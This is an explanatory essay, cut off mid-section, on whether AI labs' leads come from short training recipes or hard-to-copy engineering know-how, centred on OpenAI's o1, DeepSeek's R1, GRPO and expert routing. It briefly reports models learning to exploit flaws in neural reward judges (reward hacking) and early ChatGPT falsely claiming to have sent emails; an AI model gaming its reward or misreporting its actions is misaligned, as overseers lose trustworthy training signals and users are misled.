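# Simple recipes and engineering know-how as sources of lasting advantage for AI labs

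## Two kinds of knowledge behind an AI lab's lead

An AI lab's lead over its rivals comes from some mixture of money, computer chips, data, staff and knowledge. Some of what a lab knows fits in a few sentences, and some is distributed across hundreds of people, a large body of code and years of working habits. Researchers, executives and policy analysts disagree about which kind of knowledge could give one lab a lead that the others cannot close, and about whether the most important secrets in future will be short ones that spread quickly or bulky ones that barely spread at all.

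Two releases brought the disagreement into the open. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced o1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), contains only a sentence or two on the training method. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning from users, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model of the same type with similar results. DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and let anyone download the model. By the time *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, users had downloaded the model 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

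Some observers concluded that no lab can hold a decisive lead through secret methods. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* (2025) that rivals had matched each of OpenAI's advances, typically within months, and that the United States has "no secret ingredient" it could protect forever. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, interpreted the same events differently in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He considered R1 less interesting than V3, the model DeepSeek built it on, and argued that the real innovation was in V3 and was mostly engineering. If he is right, the speed with which R1 appeared suggests that simple recipes are hard to keep secret but leaves open whether engineering know-how is.

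### How labs make a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of them. The list for DeepSeek's V4, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has about 128,000. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and computes again. The results depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters.

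Staff begin by collecting text from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering out junk. The knowledge this requires is largely judgement about what to discard and what to mix in. DeepSeek's engineers, for instance, threw out batches of machine-generated template pages and favoured long documents such as scientific papers.

The next step is pretraining. The model predicts the next token at each point in the text. The training software measures the error, called the loss, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The larger V4 model trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, which means at least about 350,000 rounds of adjustment.

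A rule of thumb for the amount of calculation, called compute, is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use this rule to estimate the compute behind 809 models. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, made of many sub-networks of which only a few work on any one token, so only the 49 billion parameters active at a time count. Multiplying six operations by 49 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens gives about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need some 300 years for that, so labs divide the job among many chips that constantly exchange partial results. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say that pretraining takes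 weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

To get through this stage, a lab has to know how to choose the model's layout and the size of each adjustment, and how to change both the text and the settings during the run. DeepSeek, for example, started V4 on passages of about 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in steps to a million. Choices like these are easy to report in a paper. The lab also has to know how to split the model across the chips and what to do when the loss suddenly jumps in the middle of an expensive run.

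Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not much use as an assistant until post-training. Engineers first train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model's better attempts and penalises worse ones. Bengio and colleagues describe post-training as taking a moderate amount of compute and a lot of labour. The o1 and R1 models owe their skill to outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning, which rewards an attempt only when its final answer is right and leaves the model free to write a long chain of thought, the reasoning text before the answer. Labs also use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek trained separate V4 specialists for mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilled them into a single model. For post-training, a lab must know which behaviour to reward, how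 to grade it, and how to notice when a model has learned to score well without doing the task.

Finally, running the finished model for a great many users at an affordable price takes more engineering know-how.

### The terms of the debate

A *frontier lab* is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest current capability. A *recipe* here is a method that someone can state in a page or less and that any competent team can try after reading it. "Reward the model for correct final answers and let it reason at length" is a recipe. A team that can try a recipe may not succeed with it. Brundage describes the recipe behind each advance as "always relatively simple" and, in the same essay, calls scaling it up "an enormously skillful endeavor". A recipe that takes a minute to explain may also have taken years to find.

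*Know-how* is the practical ability to make a method work, and it is found in people, code, tools, logs and routines. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, gives the example of a purpose-built training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code.

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that its holders have not written down, or cannot. An engineer may sense from a wobbling loss curve that a run is about to fail without being able to list the signs. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a study of how to draw such knowledge out of people, starts from this line. If the knowledge is only unwritten, a lab, or a rival that hires the right person, can record it with some patient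 note-taking. Documents alone may still fall short. The economics paper *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) stresses that readers need tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions, and that no set of instructions is ever complete.

A *lead* is the time a rival needs to match what the leading lab can do now. In 2026, DeepSeek's engineers estimated from V4's scores on reasoning tests that it trailed the best models by roughly three to six months. Such estimates compare public releases, so they miss whatever the leaders keep for internal use, which outsiders know little about.

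A *decisive advantage* is a lead so large or so lasting that rivals cannot respond before the leader has used it. Whether a lead is decisive depends on how the leader uses it as well as how long it lasts. A few months might be enough if, as Amodei suggests is possible, AI systems help to make smarter AI systems and so turn a temporary lead into a durable one. A few months spent selling a slightly better chatbot would matter little.

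A *compute multiplier* is an improvement that gives a lab the results of more compute for the same spending. In Amodei's illustration, a multiplier of 2 lets a lab get for $5 million what used to cost $10 million. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and every once in a while one of about 10. Independent multipliers compound, so four of 1.2 give a combined multiplier of about 2.07. The same efficiency lead can therefore come from one big secret or many small ones, and the difference may matter a great deal to rivals.

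A multiplier can also be roughly converted into time. According to figures cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, if only one lab had a multiplier of two, it would be about eight months ahead of the field in efficiency.

### Length and speed

Knowledge is *leaky* if it reaches rivals quickly by any route, whether through a published paper, a conversation, a new employee, theft, close study of the product or independent rediscovery. It is *sticky* if it moves slowly or at high cost. Short ideas are not always leaky, nor bulky ones always sticky, though people often argue as if they were. One person can memorise a short idea and leave with it, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that smaller insights are harder to protect, other things being equal. But they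 say security also depends on other properties, including how many employees need the idea to do their jobs, where the lab stores it, and whether outsiders can infer it from the way the product behaves. By their account, some innovations confer an advantage for weeks and others might stay valuable for years. An idea can therefore be short or bulky and, separately, leaky or sticky, which gives four combinations.

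The training method behind o1 and R1 is the usual example of knowledge that is *simple and leaky*. Brundage thinks the advances that matter are of this kind, because their recipes are short and competent rivals with enough chips soon use them too.

Expertise in running enormous training jobs is the usual example of *complex and sticky* knowledge. In the interview *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the podcast host Shawn Wang described the infrastructure for such jobs as "a collection of hard-won expertise", possibly specific to a single data centre. He doubted that anyone could steal much of it "without also stealing the infrastructure". People who think engineering know-how protects a lead mean this kind of knowledge.

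An idea can also be simple but kept secret. The size of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is a single number, but outsiders still did not know it when Schneider and Hauser's interview appeared. Rumours about the model's design had got out, one of them on Wang's own podcast. Among methods, the most likely to stay secret is what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "a subtle training trick that leaves no obvious signature". On this view, a future breakthrough might fit on a page and still stay inside one lab for a long time, provided that few people know it and the product does not reveal it.

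The last combination is knowledge that is *complex yet leaky*. While training V4, DeepSeek's engineers stopped sudden jumps in the loss with two fixes, one of which uses slightly out-of-date parameters to decide which sub-networks handle each token. They published both, though they concede that they do not fully understand why the fixes work. Labs normally get such know-how from their own failed runs, but here rivals got it from a few paragraphs in a paper. The example is imperfect, because writing the fixes down made them much more like recipes, and the optimised code that makes them efficient to run takes more than a few paragraphs to reproduce. No prominent view starts from this combination, but engineering know-how would become complex yet leaky if staff moves, publication or AI systems that do engineering made it easy to copy.

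Another view holds that compute matters more than either kind of knowledge, so the lab with the most chips leads whatever its rivals learn. Mertens and colleagues provide statistical evidence for a version of this view limited to frontier models. Amodei's case for restricting chip exports to China also treats access to chips as what decides who leads.

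## The view that key advances are simple and spread fast

Brundage bases this view on what he saw inside OpenAI. His account starts in 2018, around the time he was working on the public release of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that now looks primitive. He writes that OpenAI repeatedly got a better network by training in much the same way at a larger scale. Other companies matched it, usually within months, and paid much less because by then they could use tricks that researchers around the world had published.

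Brundage argues that a lab needs scale and skill. Scale means millions to billions of dollars' worth of computing resources and data. Skill means dozens to hundreds of highly talented scientists and engineers who know how to apply them. Both are expensive, so not everyone can build a frontier model. But money and talent, unlike a secret, exist in many places at once, so Brundage concludes that no country can have a monopoly on the most capable AI. He allows one exception, that a leader might still pull far ahead if automated engineers start to improve AI themselves.

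Brundage's essay is limited as evidence. It is a newspaper opinion piece, and he concedes that some of its claims need more support. He doesn't list advances with the dates when rivals matched them, so readers have to partly trust his firsthand account that key advances are simple and spread fast.

Zemlin (2025) holds a stronger form of the view. Jim Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, and he thinks the head start of closed AI products has shrunk to 24 hours. His title, *We Have No Moat*, comes from a memo by an unnamed Google engineer that leaked in May 2023. (In business slang, a moat is an advantage that competitors cannot overcome.) His example is Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, released an open version a day later, though Zemlin grants that it was "not yet comparable". Deep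 Research was largely an existing model plus software that lets the model use search and work in steps. Rebuilding that software in a day is weak evidence of how long it takes to build a new kind of model, and R1 is a much better test of that.

### How outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning works

Training starts with a pretrained model and a set of questions whose answers a program can check, such as competition problems with whole-number answers. The model answers each question several times. Because it picks each token partly at random, the attempts differ. One may set up an equation, another may try out numbers, and another may make a mistake in the algebra. A program gives each attempt a 1 if its final answer matches the known one and a 0 if it does not, without grading the reasoning. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more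 likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. It repeats this cycle thousands of times with other questions.

This is a crude way to assign credit. A correct attempt may contain a mistake that the model later corrected, and the software rewards the mistake along with everything else. The method still works because useful habits, such as checking a result, are more common in successful attempts. Over millions of attempts the model uses these habits more often, and since many of them add text, the chains of thought get longer.

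The rule that decides what counts as above average is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers had introduced in 2024. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model, seen as something that chooses actions.) The software compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same question. If *G* attempts earn the rewards *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of attempt *i* is

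$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where *m* is the mean of the *G* rewards and *s* is their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose that the model makes four attempts and only one is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The rewards differ from it by 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, the squares of these differences average 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. The right attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The software pushes the tokens of the right attempt up with a weight of 1.73 and the tokens of each wrong attempt down with a weight of 0.58.

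Rare successes count for more under this rule. If one attempt in a group of 16 is right, it gets an advantage of 3.87, whereas if 15 are right, each gets only 0.26. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that question. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once in 16 attempts only about 15% of the time, compared with about 93% for a model with a 15.6% chance. The method can therefore strengthen only what the model already manages occasionally, and the main objection to this view is based on that limit.

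The full quantity that the software tries to increase has two safeguards:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big)\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

Here *q* is the question, *o*<sub>i</sub> is attempt *i*, and π is the probability that a model writes that attempt. The ratio ρ is the attempt's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the slightly older copy that produced it, so ρ starts at 1 and rises as the attempt becomes more likely. The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average over questions and attempts. Two safeguards limit how much the model changes. The "clip" term removes any benefit from raising ρ beyond 1 + ε, which helps keep one lucky answer from distorting the model. The term *D* grows as the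 model drifts away from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized.

DeepSeek published its settings as well as the formula. For the first round of reinforcement learning on R1 it set ε to 10, so an attempt can become 11 times as likely before the clip takes effect. Other labs can now copy this value, which they could not have derived from the formula. DeepSeek's researchers warn that a lower value cuts off the update for many tokens and that a higher one can make training unstable. The list of contributions in *DeepSeek-R1* credits Zhibin Gou with proposing a large value.

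GRPO's advantage over older methods is mostly convenience. The usual method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as big as the main one, to predict how well a half-finished attempt will turn out. This is hard to predict when the main model may later contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO does without the second model, which saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on mathematics with a common default setting, but nearly as well once the researchers tuned it.

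### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek used the recipe in its purest form to make R1-Zero. It started from V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model already pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It skipped the usual training on examples of good answers, on the hypothesis that human examples might keep the model from finding better ways to reason. It prompted the model only to give its reasoning first and its answer second, each between markers.

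The reward had two parts of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for following this layout. A program checked final answers in mathematics against the known ones, and ran the model's code on test cases for programming problems. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it is hard to check whether a proof is correct. Its researchers also chose not to use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges' flaws during long training runs, which is known as reward hacking.

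Each training step covered 32 questions with 16 attempts each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The run took roughly 198 hours, or a little over eight days, on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. During training, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each question. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in the model's reasoning.

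R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and followed instructions poorly, so DeepSeek built R1 from the same base in more stages. Staff first prepared a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, partly by having annotators rewrite R1-Zero's output in a more natural style. DeepSeek then ran a round of reinforcement learning, trained the model on about 800,000 supervised examples, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The following scores come from *DeepSeek-R1*. V3 is the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek made from the same base, and the figures for o1 are OpenAI's own.

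| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software (%) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts (%) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
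| IF-Eval, following format instructions (%) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 | not given |

The gains are largest where a program can check an answer quickly. DeepSeek did not apply large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software repair, because each attempt takes a long time to test, and R1 improved much less there. R1 stayed far behind o1 on questions about obscure facts. R1 solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training, and o1 solved about 80%. So R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, but not on every task.

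DeepSeek puts the cost of the reinforcement learning and the supervised data at $294,000, assuming chips rent for $2 an hour each. R1-Zero accounts for $202,000 of that. Scientific American puts the base model at about another $6 million. Neither figure covers the experiments on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model that gave DeepSeek the confidence to try the method at full size. A company that had the base model and knew the settings could have done the rest for about $294,000, but DeepSeek had to find the settings.

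DeepSeek's disclosures were unusual for a company near the frontier. It released the parameters, the formula, the settings and an account of the approaches that failed. It also released code for running the model, but neither the code for training it nor the full training data. Its researchers promised the data in the preprint but left a placeholder for the web address, though they did send the data to the referees. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September with the same method and main scores, and with samples of the data instead of the whole set. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), an early commentary, calls R1 "open weights" and not open source because of the missing data. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist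 who refereed the *Nature* paper, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that others can verify and improve the method.

Media reports in January 2025 suggested that people at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, R1 would be evidence that copying works, and much weaker evidence that the recipe does. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model's training data included AI-written text already on the web. Its researchers also ran the recipe on Qwen2-Math-7B, an open model released in August 2024, a month before o1, so its original training data could not have included o1's reasoning. With the recipe, that model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained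 version. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who was another referee, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that other labs' replication attempts suggest the recipe is probably good enough without OpenAI's data.

### The cheap replications

The replications began within days. Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, led a team that applied the R1-Zero recipe to the number game from the television show *Countdown*, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Their model, TinyZero, had about 3 billion parameters and cost less than $30 to train. "It just works", Pan wrote. The Independent's headline, *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*, overstates the result. Pan's team had reproduced the learning process in one game, where a program can check any answer instantly, but not a general reasoning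 model.

Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the training code and data that DeepSeek had not released, and other groups soon built on its code. One of them produced *Tina* (2025), a set of very small reasoning models. To save money, the researchers left the original model unchanged and trained only a small set of added parameters, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Their three main runs on Open-R1's code cost between $32 and $51 each, and in two of them testing cost slightly more than training ($17 against $15). However, they started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already taught to reason by training it on R1's outputs. *Tina* is therefore evidence that it is cheap to improve such a model further, but not that it is cheap to teach a model to reason in the first place.

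Zemlin points to a similarly cheap result from Stanford, where researchers turned an open model into a reasoning model with 1,000 worked examples, 26 minutes of training and about $30, though he notes that the base model had cost far more. He writes that the new model nearly matched o1 on mathematics problems. It was trained by imitation, not reinforcement learning, so the method is closer to distillation than to the R1-Zero recipe.

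DeepSeek's own trial on a mid-sized open model better shows how far the recipe goes without a giant base model. Its researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, as many as R1-Zero had taken. The resulting model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, close to the 50.0% of QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size, but far below R1's 79.8%. Outsiders with modest means could therefore confirm that the mechanism works, and a well-equipped lab could use it to build a respectable reasoning model, but none of these teams matched R1 with the recipe alone.

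Still, the idea spread very quickly. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American in September 2025 that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have taken some inspiration from R1.

### Why it helps to know that something works

All of these groups could read DeepSeek's paper, but DeepSeek had much less to go on when it followed OpenAI. It did have OpenAI's graphs, which, as Brundage points out, showed that o1's results improved with more compute in training and with more compute when answering. A competitor could conclude that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked and kept improving results as the scale went up.

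Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks OpenAI's proof of concept helped its followers more than any technical detail did. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* quotes him as saying that it "did most of the heavy lifting", because it led companies to form teams dedicated to replication. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, had already made the same point, writing that it is relatively easy to copy something you know works and extremely hard to do something new when you do not know whether it will work.

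Key advances spread fast partly because labs can see which research directions worked for their competitors. If a lab has ten promising directions, only one of which will pay off, and enough chips to pursue one at a time, it will find the right one on its fifth or sixth try on average. Once a competitor has shown which one works, the lab can put all its people and chips on that one.

Knowing that a method works also changes how a lab should interpret failure. Suppose a lab thinks an untested method has a one-in-five chance of being workable and that, if it is, each attempt has a 30% chance of success. After three failed attempts, the lab should lower its estimate that the method is workable to about 8%, and a sensible manager would probably stop. If a competitor has already released a product that uses the method, the lab knows that it is workable, and three failures mean only that the next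 attempt should be different. DeepSeek had failures of this kind in early experiments with a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model, when reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME. A team that did not know whether the method could work might well have concluded that it couldn't, but DeepSeek moved to larger models and the method worked.

Knowing what does not work also helps. Hendrycks guessed that hints about dead ends had leaked out slowly through conversations at San Francisco parties. His example was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and helped the program AlphaGo play Go. DeepSeek's researchers report that they tried tree search but found that text has far too many possible continuations, and that they could not train a good enough model to guide the search. The hint therefore seems to have reached them late or not at all,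 yet they still developed R1. They then published this failure, along with a failed attempt to reward individual steps of reasoning, so others can avoid repeating the experiments.

Commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment" for the United States. Brundage agrees, but only in the sense that Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, showed that a fairly advanced country could reach orbit if it made a serious effort. It did not show that the Soviet Union was ahead in technology overall.

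Such knowledge helped a small academic team come fairly close to matching Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. In late 2020 AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, by a wide margin. DeepMind did not publish its full method until 15 July 2021, the same day the academic team published its own system, RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the academics knew that AlphaFold 2 was a single system that went from a set of related protein sequences to a finished structure. They also knew that it used attention, a mechanism by which a network weighs the parts of its input against one another, and that its last stage took account of the geometry of rotations in space. They did not know the specific architecture, the measure of error used in training, or the other training tricks.

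In seven months, the academics got most of the way to matching AlphaFold 2. On a measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, their system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on the contest's proteins and AlphaFold 2 about 90%, according to figures that Epoch AI read off a published chart. They trained RoseTTAFold on 64 chips for four weeks, which Epoch AI estimates took about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, roughly half of what DeepMind had used. Some of the ten-point gap must come from using less computation. The rest is a rough measure of how much DeepMind's unpublished details helped, and it is not negligible. A competitor that needed the last ten points would still have had to wait for the paper or find the missing details itself.

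Epoch AI calls the general pattern a "four minute mile" effect, after the idea that once one runner breaks a barrier, others realise they can too, and it counts reasoning models as another instance. Several labs followed o1 within months, some using several times less training compute. The essay also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's method about two weeks after the announcement. Even if the rumour is true, two weeks understates OpenAI's lead, since OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

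All of this assumes that the leader shows its results publicly. A company can hide how it trained a model, but selling the model reveals that such a model is possible.

### The objection that R1 needed more than a recipe

The central question in Second Thoughts is why, if adding reasoning to a language model is so easy, no other lab did it before OpenAI, or at least before DeepSeek. OpenAI had worked on the techniques behind o1 for years, and rumours of the project had long circulated. Google, Meta, xAI and the larger Chinese companies all had more money than DeepSeek and would have welcomed the attention. Second Thoughts attributes the timing to a combination of circumstances: OpenAI's years of research had identified the general recipe, the recipe may work only on a very capable base model of a kind most labs lacked until recently, and DeepSeek had an exceptionally good team.

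DeepSeek's experiments support the point about the base model. After the failures with 7 and 16 billion parameters, its researchers moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion, and only then saw substantial gains. As the smaller models wrote longer answers, they tended to repeat themselves and did not get more problems right. This fits how GRPO works, since a model that never gets an answer right has nothing to learn from. The researchers add that V3-Base's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, so the model could already produce plausible solutions and reinforcement learning only had to pick out the good ones.

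However, Qwen2-Math-7B, the small open model that the researchers used to rule out contamination from o1, did improve under the same treatment. Its makers had specialised it in mathematics, so it presumably solved some contest problems from the start. Improvement seems to depend on whether the base model can already do the task occasionally. A lab gets such a model through good data and a well-run pretraining job, which are too complex to describe in a page.

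The team matters for a similar reason. To train R1, DeepSeek's engineers had to write software that generated answers on many chips at once, checked them on other machines while the chips stayed busy, and then updated a model of 671 billion parameters. They copied the most heavily used sub-networks to keep the load even, and sorted answers by length to waste less memory and time. The paper summarizes this work but doesn't include the code. In a passage that Second Thoughts quotes, Amodei says he thinks that producing R1 from V3 was probably very cheap and that several companies could make such a model, but only if they start from a strong pretrained one. He expects their ability to do so to be temporary, because the cost of keeping up will rise as everyone puts more compute into reinforcement learning.

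People who think that key advances spread fast accept most of this. Brundage lists skill as one of his two ingredients and credits it for DeepSeek's success with fewer chips. But they reply that many groups have a strong base model and a capable team. Hendrycks, writing in January 2025, thought it "safe to assume almost everyone has an o1-level model at least internally". He thought the big labs had been in less of a hurry to release one because waiting another month or two made a model both cheaper and better. He also thought that o1 could be replicated on top of a good base model without tens of thousands of top-end chips. Anyone can now download DeepSeek's V3, so a team can start with a strong base model that it did not train.

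The pattern has held since then, at least in capability. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights it planned to release. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026), its scores on popular benchmarks were close to those of the best models of the time, as R1's had been. But while outside providers had offered R1 at about a thirtieth of what OpenAI charged for o1, Moonshot did not price Kimi K3 as a discount substitute. Kimi K3 therefore gives more support to Brundage's claim that followers catch up than to his claim that they do so cheaply, though price is only a loose guide to what a model cost to make.

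## The view that engineering know-how protects a lead

Others accept that recipes spread fast but think this does little to settle whether a lead will last, because a team that has read a recipe still has to get it to work. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was leading its post-training team in 2024 when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that better post-training was "something of a moat". He said post-training is a very complex operation that takes many skilled people and "a lot of tacit knowledge and organizational knowledge".

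Other remarks in the interview illustrate this knowledge. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi, which they could not do. Schulman's team fixed this with roughly 30 examples of the model explaining that it lacked the ability, and the fix carried over to abilities that the examples never mentioned. Schulman also suspected that chatbots were long-winded partly because human raters judged one message at a time, so a short reply ending in a question looked incomplete. Each of these facts can be passed on in a sentence, but a post-training team presumably knows a great many of them and also has to know which ones apply to the model it is training now.

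Schulman conceded that a smaller company can distil a stronger model or use it as a judge, which he thought "catches you up to a large extent". Know-how protects a lab less when rivals can use its model's outputs to train their own.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made a broader claim in a Chinese interview of July 2024, which the newsletter ChinaTalk translated in *Deepseek*. The interviewer asked whether rivals would quickly copy multi-head latent attention, a design that DeepSeek had published that May and that cut one part of the model's memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. Liang answered that the moats companies create by keeping technology closed are temporary, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. In the translation that Fortune (2025) printed, he said that "our real moat lies in our team's growth", meaning that DeepSeek's staff accumulate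 know-how and form an organisation capable of innovation. He therefore thought DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing papers. When the interviewer reminded him that he had denied there were technological secrets, he replied, "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost."

On this view, a method can be public and simple to describe and still take a skilled team months to get working. Latent attention is an example. A young researcher thought of it after reviewing how attention designs had evolved, and DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months getting it to work.

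Liang also estimated in 2024 that the best Chinese labs needed about twice as much compute as the best labs abroad because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently, or about four times as much in total. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, the pace that the RAND researchers cite, a fourfold gap equals about 16 months of progress.

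Schulman and Liang both ran teams, so each had some interest in saying that teams matter. Liang also does not think that know-how is all that matters. In the 2024 interview he named the ban on shipments of advanced chips as DeepSeek's real problem. The Low Down reported that a purported transcript of his May 2026 meeting with investors later circulated online. In it, according to OODA Loop, Liang describes access to compute as the main gap between the United States and China.

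### Routing tokens to experts

DeepSeek's V3, the model R1 was built on, illustrates such know-how well because the company documented it in unusual detail. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model like V4, and according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token. This design lets a model store a great deal while keeping the compute per token low, but engineers have to decide which experts handle which tokens and then get the tokens to those experts.

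A token travels through V3 as a list of 7,168 numbers, which 61 successive layers modify. All but the first three layers contain 256 experts, which are small networks of identical shape, and one further expert that every token visits. A component called the router picks eight of the 256 for each token. It holds a list of numbers *e*<sub>i</sub> for each expert *i* and compares it with the token's list *u*:

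$$s_i = \text{sigmoid}(u \cdot e_i)$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The sigmoid function then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Training adjusts the router's lists *e*<sub>i</sub> along with the rest of the model, including the experts.

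Without intervention, training tends to concentrate tokens on a few experts. At first the experts differ only by chance. An expert that happens to get more tokens gets more training, so it improves, earns higher scores and gets still more tokens. An expert that gets no tokens gets no corrections and cannot improve. In the extreme case, called routing collapse, a few experts process nearly all the tokens, and the lab has paid for billions of idle parameters. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains this problem.

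Imbalance also wastes chip time. DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 chips, four to a chip. If the experts on one chip receive twice the average number of tokens, the other 63 chips finish early and wait.

The traditional remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty that the training software tries to reduce along with the prediction error. DeepSeek's version is

$$L = \alpha \sum_i f_i P_i$$

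where *f*<sub>i</sub> is the number of tokens that expert *i* received divided by its fair share, *P*<sub>i</sub> is the average fraction of the total score that the router gave it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Take four experts, with one chosen per token. If the load is even, every *f* is 1 and every *P* is 0.25, so the sum is 1. If every token goes to the first expert, which gets 70% of the score, its *f* is 4 and the sum is 2.8. Training then pushes down the scores of the busy expert.

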